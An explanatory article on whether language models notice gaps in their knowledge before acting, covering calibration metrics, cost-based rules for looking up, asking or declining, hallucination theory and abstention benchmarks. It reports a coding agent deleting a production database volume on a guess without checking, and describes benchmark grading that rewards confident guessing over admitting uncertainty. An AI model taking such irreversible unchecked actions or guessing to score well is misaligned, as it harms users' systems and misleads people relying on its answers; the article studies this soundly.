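# Can AI models detect gaps in their own knowledge before acting on them?

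## What counts as a gap in a model's knowledge, and what detecting it means

Large language models answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks such as writing and running software, relying on facts and concepts they learned in training. Some of the knowledge they need is missing, and some of what they learned is false or inconsistent. Researchers have tried to find out whether a model can detect such a gap before acting on it by asking models how confident they are, comparing a model's answers with one another, reading signals inside the network, and watching models work as agents, which are systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Much of the vocabulary comes from the psychology of human memory.

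A simple example comes from Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which describes the company's model playing the video game Pokémon Red/Blue. The model acted as though it needed an item called TEA and spent "many, many hours" looking for it, but TEA exists only in the game's later remakes.

Searching from place to place would have been reasonable if the item had existed, since each failure would have been a reason to try somewhere else. The error was in one piece of foundational knowledge, a fact or concept that later steps of an answer or plan depend on. When such a piece is wrong, each later step can still make sense given the one before, so someone who checks the steps one at a time finds little to object to.

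### Three different faults

The missing tea is a knowledge gap, meaning something the model needs to know but either doesn't know or is wrong about. A better-informed player would have known the correct fact.

Incoherent knowledge is a different fault. Suppose a model correctly explains that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, then schedules a delivery for 29 February 2100. The model isn't missing a fact, so asking it for the rule wouldn't reveal the problem. Concept tests can reveal it because they compare the rule a model states with how the model applies it, and only that comparison exposes the error.

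There are also task gaps, where the information is missing from the request or the environment, or is contradictory, so no model could know it. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to recover eleven records when only five ever existed.

Distinguishing these cases matters in practice because they need different remedies. Looking something up can close a knowledge gap, but a task gap requires the agent to stop or go back to whoever set the task. Looking something up may not help with incoherent knowledge, because a model that looks up the leap-year rule finds the rule it already had.

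*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, sorts the reasons for abstention (declining to answer or act) by whether they come from the query, the model's knowledge, or human values. A query may be ambiguous, or ask for something no person or model could know. Those problems with the query are separate from a model being unsure of an answer that others have.

Much of the research on agents tests task gaps, but the results are easily misread as evidence about knowledge gaps. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they measure what a task permits, not what an agent can solve, though the word "self-awareness" in their title makes the two easy to confuse. Results from question-and-answer tests are misread in a similar way. MetaMedQA, a medical benchmark, includes malformed questions and questions about fictional concepts, yet the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues,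 2026) counts it among the studies that find models unaware of the limits of their knowledge.

The two abilities overlap. To flag an invented disease, a model has to tell unfamiliar names from familiar ones, and that would also help with real diseases it has never come across. But the agent with the eleven records can inspect the system it is working on, and Chen and colleagues build their tasks so that decisive evidence turns up at some point. A game doesn't list the items it lacks, so success at noticing blockers in the environment is only weak evidence of whether the same agent would have doubted that the game contained the tea.

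### Why a model has no list of what it lacks

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its neural network uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training adjusts the network's weights, typically billions of numbers, so that its predictions fit a very large body of text. The model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can produce from those weights without looking anything up.

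A model's parametric knowledge, the knowledge stored in its weights, is sparser for rare facts. The capital of France appears in countless documents, and each one pushes the weights in the same direction. The birth date of a minor nineteenth-century official may appear in only two, and the rest of training can easily erase their effect. The model can still produce a plausible date for anybody because it has seen so many birth dates. Parametric knowledge also ends at a training cutoff, the date of the latest text in the training data. The weights contain nothing about later events, and they retain the old versions of facts that have since changed, possibly as strongly as when those versions were true.

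A language model produces a next token whether or not it has the relevant fact, unlike a database, which returns an empty result when an entry is missing. Its weights contain no list of missing facts to check. The probabilities for the next token may spread out more when the model is guessing, but they also spread out when there are several good ways to phrase a correct answer, so the spread is at best a clue.

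People have no such inventory either, so lacking one doesn't show that models can't detect gaps. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) started from two findings that looked paradoxical. People who fail to recall an answer can still judge, better than chance, whether they would recognise it. And people can say "no, I don't know that" faster than they could have searched their memory for it. Nelson and Narens proposed that a quick, preliminary "feeling of knowing" comes before the search and determines whether it begins. This feeling may rest on indirect cues, such as having no memory of meeting the question before.

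People can detect gaps in their knowledge without a list, but they do it by inference from cues that can be misleading. For example, some people asked for the capital of Australia recall Sydney and feel that they know the answer. In the late 1970s, Nelson and Narens also ran experiments in which people saw pairs of numbers and words once and then judged which ones they would later recognise. The judgments were very consistent but had almost no predictive value. The eventual explanation was that the pairs had never registered well enough in long-term memory for people to monitor them. If something similar is true of language models, their warnings would be least reliable where their parametric knowledge is thinnest, which is where warnings matter most. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's uncertainty will match the gaps in its knowledge.

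### Monitoring, control and four questions

Judging one's own knowledge is different from acting on that judgment. Psychologists study both under the name metacognition, a field that owes a good deal to John Flavell's 1979 work on what people know about their own thinking. Nelson and Narens gave the distinction its standard form, with one level that remembers or solves problems and a higher level that keeps a model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the lower level to the higher one, and control is the flow back down, which can start, continue or stop an action.

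*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark built on this framework, distinguishes a system that receives accurate information about its errors but doesn't change its behavior from one that applies a blanket policy without telling its errors from its successes. A model that declines every question is an example of the second kind. It never gives a wrong answer, but it hasn't detected any gaps in its knowledge. For this reason, Chen and colleagues pair their impossible tasks with feasible ones, where stopping counts as a failure.

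The word "metacognition" itself is not much help in sorting the evidence. Liu and colleagues find no agreed definition for language models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that writers apply the term to anything from confidence scores to a model's comments on its own output. Four narrower questions do more work:

- Does a warning signal exist? Something in the network's activity, or in the pattern of its outputs, has to differ between the cases where the model is right and those where it is wrong.
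- Can the model report the signal, for instance as a stated confidence or an "I don't know"?
- Does the model use it, by checking, asking, changing the plan or stopping?
- Does it do so before the action is taken?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Liu and colleagues describe work in which a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, improved decisions about when to use a tool. This shows that the activations contained the signal, but the probe was added from outside, and the model's own judgment played no part in the improvement. Models can also report a gap without acting on it, at least for task gaps. In one condition tested by Chen and colleagues, agents identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 impossible tasks but properly stopped for the right reason in 26.

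The timing of judgments about one's own knowledge gets less attention than it should. Nelson and Narens separate judgments about an answer already given from judgments about one still to come, and *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* cites evidence that the two abilities are separable in humans. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) applies the second kind to language models by asking for a feeling-of-knowing judgment before the model attempts a problem.

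Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had an outage of more than 30 hours in April 2026. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment (a test copy of a live system) when it ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the production database. When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked the volume's identifier or read the provider's documentation, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

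On that account this was a knowledge gap, since the answer was there to look up. As a diagnosis the explanation is quite good. It also came after the data were gone. A wrong sentence in a conversation leaves room for a correction in the next one, but a deletion may not, so how early a warning has to come depends on what the action is. (Crane puts more of the blame on the cloud provider, whose interface allowed the deletion without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume.)

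Another difficulty is that the agent generated this explanation afterwards, when asked what had gone wrong. The explanation may be accurate, but it is not a log of what happened in the network when the agent deleted the volume. Nelson and Narens sensibly treated people's introspective reports like the view through a telescope, which should be tested for distortion before anyone relies on it.

Control depends on accurate monitoring. In a study that Nelson and Narens describe, students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure of getting it right, but they then recalled only 49% of the items. The students acted on their judgments of what they had learned, but those judgments were wrong for about half the items.

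### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two measures of how good a model's stated confidence is. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the model is right. Discrimination is how well those probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

A model that answers a hundred questions, assigns 80% confidence to each answer, and gets eighty right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify the twenty errors. A second model might also get eighty right, but assign 65% confidence to every correct answer and 55% to every wrong one. This model is badly calibrated, yet discarding its answers below 60% removes every error and keeps every correct answer.

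Three measures are common:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, use ten bins of equal width.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
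- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

Low is good for ECE and the Brier score. For AUROC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | Always says 80% | Says 65% when right, 55% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.39 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
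| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The Brier score combines the two qualities and, in this example, is the same for both models. Discrimination is more valuable for catching gaps before acting, because a simple rescaling can correct the second model's numbers but can't add the information missing from the first model's. Nelson and Narens make much the same point about human confidence, quoting earlier researchers who judged discrimination (they call it resolution) the more fundamental property.

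A model's skill at a task makes its ability to detect gaps in its knowledge harder to measure. Li and colleagues also score models on "knowledge boundary" by asking, after each answer, whether the model thinks it knows how to solve the problem. The score is the share of cases in which the model is right and answers yes, or is wrong and answers no. A model that always answers yes therefore gets a score equal to its accuracy, so a better-informed model can look more self-aware without assessing itself. Liu and colleagues describe a partial remedy from psychology, a ratio that divides the sensitivity of a person's confidence by the person's ability at the task. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence captures all the information available from the evidence behind the answer.

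All these measures grade one answer at a time, but a plan usually depends on several. Suppose a plan depends on ten independent premises, each 95% likely to be right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Verifying five of them beforehand raises that chance to about 77%. Reaching 95% without any checking would require each premise to be about 99.5% likely to be right.

Real premises are rarely independent. A model that has mixed up two versions of a game will probably be wrong about several items at once, so the chance that every premise in the plan is true is higher than 60%. Some false premises are also harmless, and the model discovers others while carrying out the plan. Even so, small risks add up, and good calibration doesn't solve that problem. A model that correctly gives each of the ten premises a 95% chance of being true, and checks only premises below 90%,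 will check none of them.

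## When an agent should act, look up, ask or decline, and why training rewards guessing

Whether 90% is a sensible cutoff for checking a premise depends on what a mistake would cost and what the check would cost. Let p be the probability that the premise is right, L the loss from acting on it when it is wrong, c the cost of looking it up, and p′ the probability of being right after the lookup. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Looking it up first costs c + (1 − p′)L, because a lookup can also end in a wrong answer. Acting at once is therefore cheaper only when

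p > p′ − c/L

With L = 20, c = 1 and p′ = 0.97, the threshold is 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92. For a premise that is 80% likely to be right, the expected loss is 4 if the agent acts on it and 1.6 if the agent looks it up. At 95%, the expected loss is 1 for acting and still 1.6 for looking it up. So an agent with ten premises at 95% may be right to check none of them if the loss from each mistake is 20. If that loss is 100, the threshold rises to 0.96 and the agent should check all ten.

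By the same inequality, a lookup is worth doing when the gain in reliability, p′ − p, is greater than c/L. For incoherent knowledge, as in the leap-year example, that gain may be zero.

### Asking and declining

An agent can also ask a person or decline to act. Suppose asking causes a loss of 5 from interruption and delay and leaves a 0.5% chance of error, while declining causes a loss of 12, the value of the work left undone. The agent should act at once only if p, the probability that its action is right, is above 1 − m/L, where L is the loss from a wrong action and m is the smallest expected loss among the alternatives.

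| Loss from a wrong act | Cost of looking up | Cost of asking | Cost of declining | Act at once only above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 12 | 92% |
| 100 | 4 | 5.5 | 12 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 31 | 10 | 12 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 301 | 55 | 12 | 99.88% |

As the loss grows, the best alternative changes from looking up to asking, and then to declining. Reversibility matters because it changes L. If the agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, the loss is the time that takes plus whatever goes wrong in the meantime, but without a backup the loss is the file itself. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production database could have read the volume's identifier with almost no effort, so by this rule it would have needed to be nearly certain to skip that step.

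The rule assumes that p is accurate. If an agent estimates that a premise is 95% likely to be true when the correct figure is 80%, it will act on the premise with an expected loss of 4, compared with 1.6 for a lookup. This is a failure of monitoring. An agent that estimates p correctly but still acts when the rule favors a lookup has a failure of control.

Assigning a fixed penalty to asking is also too simple, since the person may be busy with other agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one human. Each lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept, and can search old records for it, ask the manager, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. The records may not contain the answer, and each failed search makes it more likely that they don't. In the paper's numerical example,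 the records contain the answer with probability 0.6, and if they do, each search has a 0.5 chance of finding it. The first search therefore succeeds with probability 0.30. If all earlier searches failed, the probability falls to 0.21 for the second and about 0.02 for the sixth.

The best policy for an agent with no other work left is to search until a set number of searches have failed, then ask. That number depends on the penalty for interrupting the manager. In the example, the penalty is 0.1 for each search and 1 for each period of delay, and the manager is free half the time. If the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. At 3 it should ask after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six.

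Less obviously, having other work to do can make it right for an agent to ask sooner. The agent can do that work while the manager answers, whereas searching would take time away from it. In one of the paper's cases, adding a single unit of work raises the probability that the human has to answer under the optimal policy from 0.5 to 0.75. An agent therefore shouldn't be judged by how rarely it asks. Wang and colleagues also show that no priority score computed from one task alone can always pick the right question to answer first, because adding a third task can reverse the best order of the other two.

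This model is a theory of control that assumes perfect monitoring, meaning the agent already knows what it is missing. It also assumes that the agent knows the probabilities and that human answers and successful searches are always correct. The missing item is typically an unstated preference, which is a task gap.

### How good the warning has to be

A real agent has at best a warning signal that is sometimes wrong. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 premises are wrong, and its check catches 80% of the errors but also flags 10% of the correct premises. The check will flag 135 premises, 40 wrong and 95 correct, so about 70% of its warnings will be false, and it will still miss 10 errors.

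That may sound poor, but when a mistake costs 20 and a lookup costs 1 the check is well worth having. Acting on all 1,000 premises costs 1,000. Looking them all up costs 1,600, because the lookups cost 1,000 and 3% of the premises are still wrong afterwards. Looking up only the flagged ones costs about 416: 135 for the lookups, 81 for the errors that survive them and 200 for the 10 that the check missed. (This supposes that lookups work as well on flagged premises as on others, which is probably generous.)

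The same check isn't good enough for an irreversible act. Of the 865 premises it passes, 10 are wrong, or about 1.2%. When the penalty for a mistake is 1,000, the agent must be 99% certain, so it should ask about those premises too. A rule to confirm every irreversible act would work better than relying on the check.

A yes-or-no check with these error rates has an AUROC of 0.85, which is about as good as current methods get. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found that most AUROCs fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by declining to answer, the model has to give up 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it still gives up about 28%, and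 it gives up less than 5% only when the AUROC is 0.95 or higher.

These figures apply to a model that can only answer or decline. If an agent that can look things up wrongly doubts a correct answer, it does an unnecessary lookup instead of withholding the answer. A mediocre signal of uncertainty is therefore more useful to it than to a chatbot without tools.

### Why a base model makes up facts

Developers train language models in two main stages. Pretraining fits the model to text, as described earlier, and produces a base model. Post-training then adjusts the base model to follow instructions and give useful answers. According to the theoretical work, each stage leads models to guess for a different reason.

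Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a base model that fits its training text well must invent some facts, even when the text contains no errors and the world never changes. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from any rule. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday.

The argument uses a standard statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate, which estimates the probability that the next observation will be new as the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once. If half of the lunch reports in the training text occur once, about half of any further lunch reports will be new. A base model that matches the distribution of real text must then put about half of its probability for lunch reports on ones it has never seen. It cannot tell which of those are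 true, and vastly more of them are false, so about half of the lunch reports it generates will be false. More exactly, the rate of hallucination (plausible falsehoods) is very likely to be at least the share of facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small.

A model is "calibrated" here if the statements it generates with a given probability occur about that often in real text. This is separate from whether the model can say how sure it is when asked.

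Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to prompts and to training text that includes "I don't know". They did so by linking generation to classification. Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid statements, drawn as they occur in real text, and half are random errors, and the task is to label each one. Any language model can serve as the classifier if it counts a statement as valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They prove that

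error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in classification − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often statements fall above the threshold in the model's text and how often they do in real text.

The factor of 2 arises because a false statement that the classifier accepts has a probability of more than 1/E in the model's output but only 1/(2E) in the test, so the mistake counts at least twice as much in generation. The classifier can also reject true statements. A calibrated model puts as much total probability below the threshold as real text does, and valid statements can take up only a little of it, so the rest goes to errors.

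The bound is nearly exact for a birthday that never appears in the training data. A model with no information gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but true statements make up half of the test, so its error rate is 1/2. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

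This model is wrong nearly every time, but its ignorance is easy to see because it gives every date in the year the same probability. The error appears when the software picks one of those dates and prints it. So the theorem gives no reason to think that gaps are undetectable. Kalai and Vempala make the same point and consider their result consistent with studies in which models could identify their own hallucinations.

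If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using a controlled setting where they defined which facts were true and which the model had seen. When they deliberately made a model miscalibrated by concentrating its probability on facts it had learned well, it hallucinated less.

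The bound doesn't apply to facts that appear many times or that follow from rules. It therefore doesn't explain invented citations, perhaps the best-known kind of hallucination, because most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since the network's weights have to store much more than titles. The bound doesn't explain the search for TEA in Pokémon either, since the item is presumably well documented.

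Several writers have concluded that hallucination is inevitable. Some argue from computability theory, and Yona and colleagues recount its proofs that no computable model can verify every truth. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the general claim, a program that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it models ordinary text so badly that it isn't calibrated in their sense, so the bound doesn't apply to it. OpenAI's own summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, replies more briefly that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

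### Why the guessing survives post-training

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages it. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than declining. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

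Benchmarks affect training indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and the version they release. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave a little. One of the nine, SWE-bench, scores how well models repair real software. A model that submits a broken patch gets the same zero as one that reports it isn't sure how to fix the problem.

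They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything, with 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone. When they told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers counted and that it should guess, it almost stopped declining and got 21.8% right, more than o4-mini, but its errors rose to 76.7%.

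Those totals are some evidence that GPT-5-mini could monitor its own knowledge. It was right on about 43% of the questions it first chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of all the questions, but its overall accuracy rose by only about 6 percentage points. If it did about as well as before on the questions it had already been answering, roughly one in ten of the extra guesses was right. The model had therefore mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, but it still answered too many, since fewer than half of its original answers were correct.

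### Penalties for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)k on average, which is positive only when p > k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set that fraction equal to t and solve for k:

k = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, an error corrected in the *Nature* version.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right then earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. This is the earlier decision rule with declining as the only alternative. A right answer scores 4 points more than a wrong one and 1 point more than declining, so the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

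Penalties like this are old, and several school examinations have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, a practice they call an open rubric, and that established benchmarks should adopt it. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses and one that declines may differ only in the penalty they assume.

In February 2026 the researchers tested open rubrics on four models then at the frontier: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading the safeguard looked harmful, because Gemini's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61. With an open rubric and a penalty of 1, Gemini's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models also improved. The safeguard helped when the stated penalty was zero too, but that result is weaker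 evidence because the researchers used a different prompt to pick the better of the two answers.

Without the safeguard, all four models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, as they should have. But at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, which is worse than a program that declined every question would have done. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although its instructions had told it to answer only above that level.

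### Would better scoring be enough?

Those negative scores could come from poor monitoring or poor control, and we can't tell which from the theory. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a related criticism of Kalai and colleagues, who name two causes of hallucination but don't separate them empirically. The two causes are that the model can't retrieve the fact and that training rewards it for answering anyway. GPT-5-mini's change of behavior under a new instruction is evidence that incentives cause some of the hallucination, but it doesn't show how much would remain if the incentives were perfect.

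Yona and colleagues expect much of the problem to remain. They argue that most gains in factual accuracy have come from models learning more facts, and that models have improved little at telling what they know from what they don't. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, most frontier models answer nearly everything and make many errors, while those that decline more also decline questions they would have answered correctly. None combines high accuracy with few errors. Yona and colleagues propose that models keep giving doubtful answers but word them as doubtful. Kalai and colleagues accept that grading answers only as right, wrong or declined is too crude for an answer such as "I would guess...".

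Both sides could be right. Penalties give a model an incentive to use whatever warning signal it has, while Yona and colleagues doubt that the signal is good enough. Training with penalties might also improve the signal, but neither side's evidence shows whether it does.

Kalai and colleagues suggested that a single model could be the best at every threshold once questions state the threshold. However, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which uses the same penalty formula in training, cites earlier work in which one model struggled to follow arbitrary targets.

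Agents face a harder problem because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, in ordinary use nobody states the penalty for an error. An agent about to delete a storage volume isn't told that a mistake loses 10,000 points, so it has to estimate the penalty L as well as p. An open rubric states L, so a model could do well on tests that use one and still misjudge which of its actions are dangerous.

Some evaluations have begun to penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a factual benchmark that cites Kalai and colleagues, adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Its prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly but gives no number, so it isn't a full open rubric. Kalai and colleagues note that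 Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" with the same point values. But they wanted the main benchmarks to change, because they expected separate hallucination tests to have little influence alongside those benchmarks. That change had not happened by September 2026, when *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still described a field that generally doesn't measure calibration and rewards confident guessing.

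## Tests with questions a model cannot answer

One way to test whether a model notices what it doesn't know is to ask it questions it can't answer and count how often it declines. Yin and colleagues published an early set of such questions, SelfAware, in 2023. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) describes its unanswerable questions as subjective, speculative or scientifically unsettled, each with an answerable counterpart. Yin and colleagues put the questions to twenty models and used an automatic detector to find replies that expressed uncertainty.

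Later benchmarks mostly follow this design. Researchers mix questions that a model should decline with questions that it should answer, so that they can catch models that decline everything. They usually have a second language model sort the replies, because a model can decline in many ways, such as saying it doesn't know, asking for a missing detail or pointing out a false assumption.

A question may be unanswerable because it leaves out necessary information (a task gap) or because the model lacks a fact (a knowledge gap). If a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give the dog without mentioning its weight, nobody can work out the dose. But the winner of an election held after a model's training cutoff is a definite fact that a later model may have. Only questions with a definite answer test for a knowledge gap, and they are harder to collect because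 a question that one model cannot answer may be easy for another.

### Questions that nobody can answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting necessary information from mathematics problems. A small Llama model judged whether each reply declined to answer, and was right on 88% of a sample that people had labeled. The rate at which models declined ranged from near-perfect on one set of famous unknowns to almost zero on a medical dataset. Larger versions of Llama did hardly any better than small ones.

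Developers train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues' best-known finding is that two of these models declined to answer 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they came from. Sometimes the reasoning models expressed doubt about the question in their working but gave a definite answer anyway, which is a failure of control. The team also tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The stage that rewards verifiably correct answers made the models decline to answer less often, as one would expect if rewarding correct answers alone encourages guessing.

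These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the models tested included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also mostly concern task gaps, because only one of the benchmark's six categories clearly depends on what a particular model has learned. That category is "stale" questions, about events too recent for the training data. On the dataset of such questions, more accurate models tended to decline to answer less often. The medical benchmark MetaMedQA (Griot and colleagues, 2025), which uses malformed questions and fictional concepts, also mostly tests task gaps.

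Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two abilities in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has more than 3,500 questions from six datasets, including some from SelfAware. A model can answer, output "Data Uncertain" if the question is unclear or incomplete, or output "Model Uncertain" if the question is fine but beyond its ability. The researchers count an answerable question as beyond a model's ability if that model fails to answer it correctly.

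Each label has an F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases a model catches with the share of its uses of the label that are correct (100 is perfect). On factual questions, most of the 18 models were much better at identifying faulty questions than their own limits. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for faulty questions and 29.0 for its own limits, and Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 and 4.0. The two scores were closer for GPT-4o (78.2 and 66.6) and Claude Sonnet 4 (74.2 and 67.4).

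Ren and colleagues report that "thinking" versions of models, which reason at length, often do worse. The drop is clearest in mathematics, where the score for admitting limits fell in all five Qwen3 comparisons, in one case from 84.8 to zero. On factual questions, which test for knowledge gaps more directly, the same score rose in three of the five comparisons (from 4.0 to 35.6 for Qwen3-8B), barely changed in one and fell in one. The mathematics results therefore don't show that reasoning makes models worse at noticing missing facts.

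A model could also get 100 on both scores without answering anything or knowing anything about its own abilities, if it recognized every faulty question and labeled all the others "Model Uncertain". Only the separate accuracy figure would reveal this. For example, GPT-5 mini got 2.4% of the factual questions right, compared with 15.6% for the older GPT-4o mini, but the low figure seems to reflect how often it declined to answer more than a lack of knowledge.

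### Names that researchers made up

Researchers can invent something to guarantee that a model has never learned about it. *HalluLens* (2025) tested models with requests for information about invented animals, plants and medicines, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". Strictly, an invented name is a task gap, but a model normally has to recognize that the name is unfamiliar before it can flag it.

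For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of over two trillion tokens from web pages, books and papers. They then asked models about the rest, sometimes asking whether the thing existed and sometimes assuming it did and asking what it meant, when it began or where it was discovered.

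The wording of the question made a large difference. Six widely used open models treated an invented thing as real in 16.2% of replies overall when asked whether it existed and 33.4% when asked what it meant. With little reasoning, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B accepted invented terms 4% of the time when asked whether they existed, 55% when asked what they meant and 73% when asked for a place. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted invented terms 3% of the time when asked about existence and 35% when asked about meaning, but it accepted invented names of events and works about 29% of the time with either question.

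These cases are some of the most useful evidence about acting on false beliefs. In many of them, the model could report that the term wasn't real, but only when asked. The model that searched for TEA in Pokémon had already assumed that the item existed, and nobody asked it to check. A planning step that checked whether each object in the plan exists might catch such errors before the model builds on them.

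There is some evidence that invented terms can stand in for real ones that a model barely knows. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt type and dataset, Jung and Gonen found that abstention rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with those for rare real concepts, and at only 0.322 with those for common ones. However, a model that declines often will tend to do so on both rare and invented concepts, so the correlation doesn't establish that the model can identify which rare concepts it doesn't know.

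Some of the invented terms also have a fairly obvious meaning. For example, anyone who knows that levamisole is a drug could reasonably explain "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by the drug, but the scoring counts any such explanation as a hallucination. This probably inflates the error rates for questions about meaning, though it wouldn't explain why models also supply dates and places.

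Specialist training didn't reliably help. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma trained on medical material, treated 47% of invented medical terms as real, compared with 90% for the general model. BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral, did worse than the general model, at 76% compared with 67%.

### Recent events, obscure facts and withheld values

Şenol and colleagues compared invented names with real facts in a set of 3,000 questions, divided equally among four kinds. The first kind is about invented people, places, works and so on, the second is about events after the model's cutoff, and the third is about real but obscure facts. In the fourth, the model receives a short document with one value blacked out and has to say what that value is. For their main analysis, they ran 14 models in August 2026 without tools or reasoning.

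The following figures, calculated from the published scores, separate right answers from wrong ones. A right answer was possible on only half of the questions, because the other half were about invented things or withheld values, which the model could not know.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 10.3% | 16.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.9% | 11.2% | 85.9% |
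| DeepSeek V4 | 10.3% | 32.3% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 49.7% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.9% | 63.1% | 28.0% |

Claude 5 Sonnet was more cautious than DeepSeek V4 and gave half as many wrong answers, but it gave just as many right ones. Claude 3 Haiku gave even fewer wrong answers, but it also answered hardly anything correctly.

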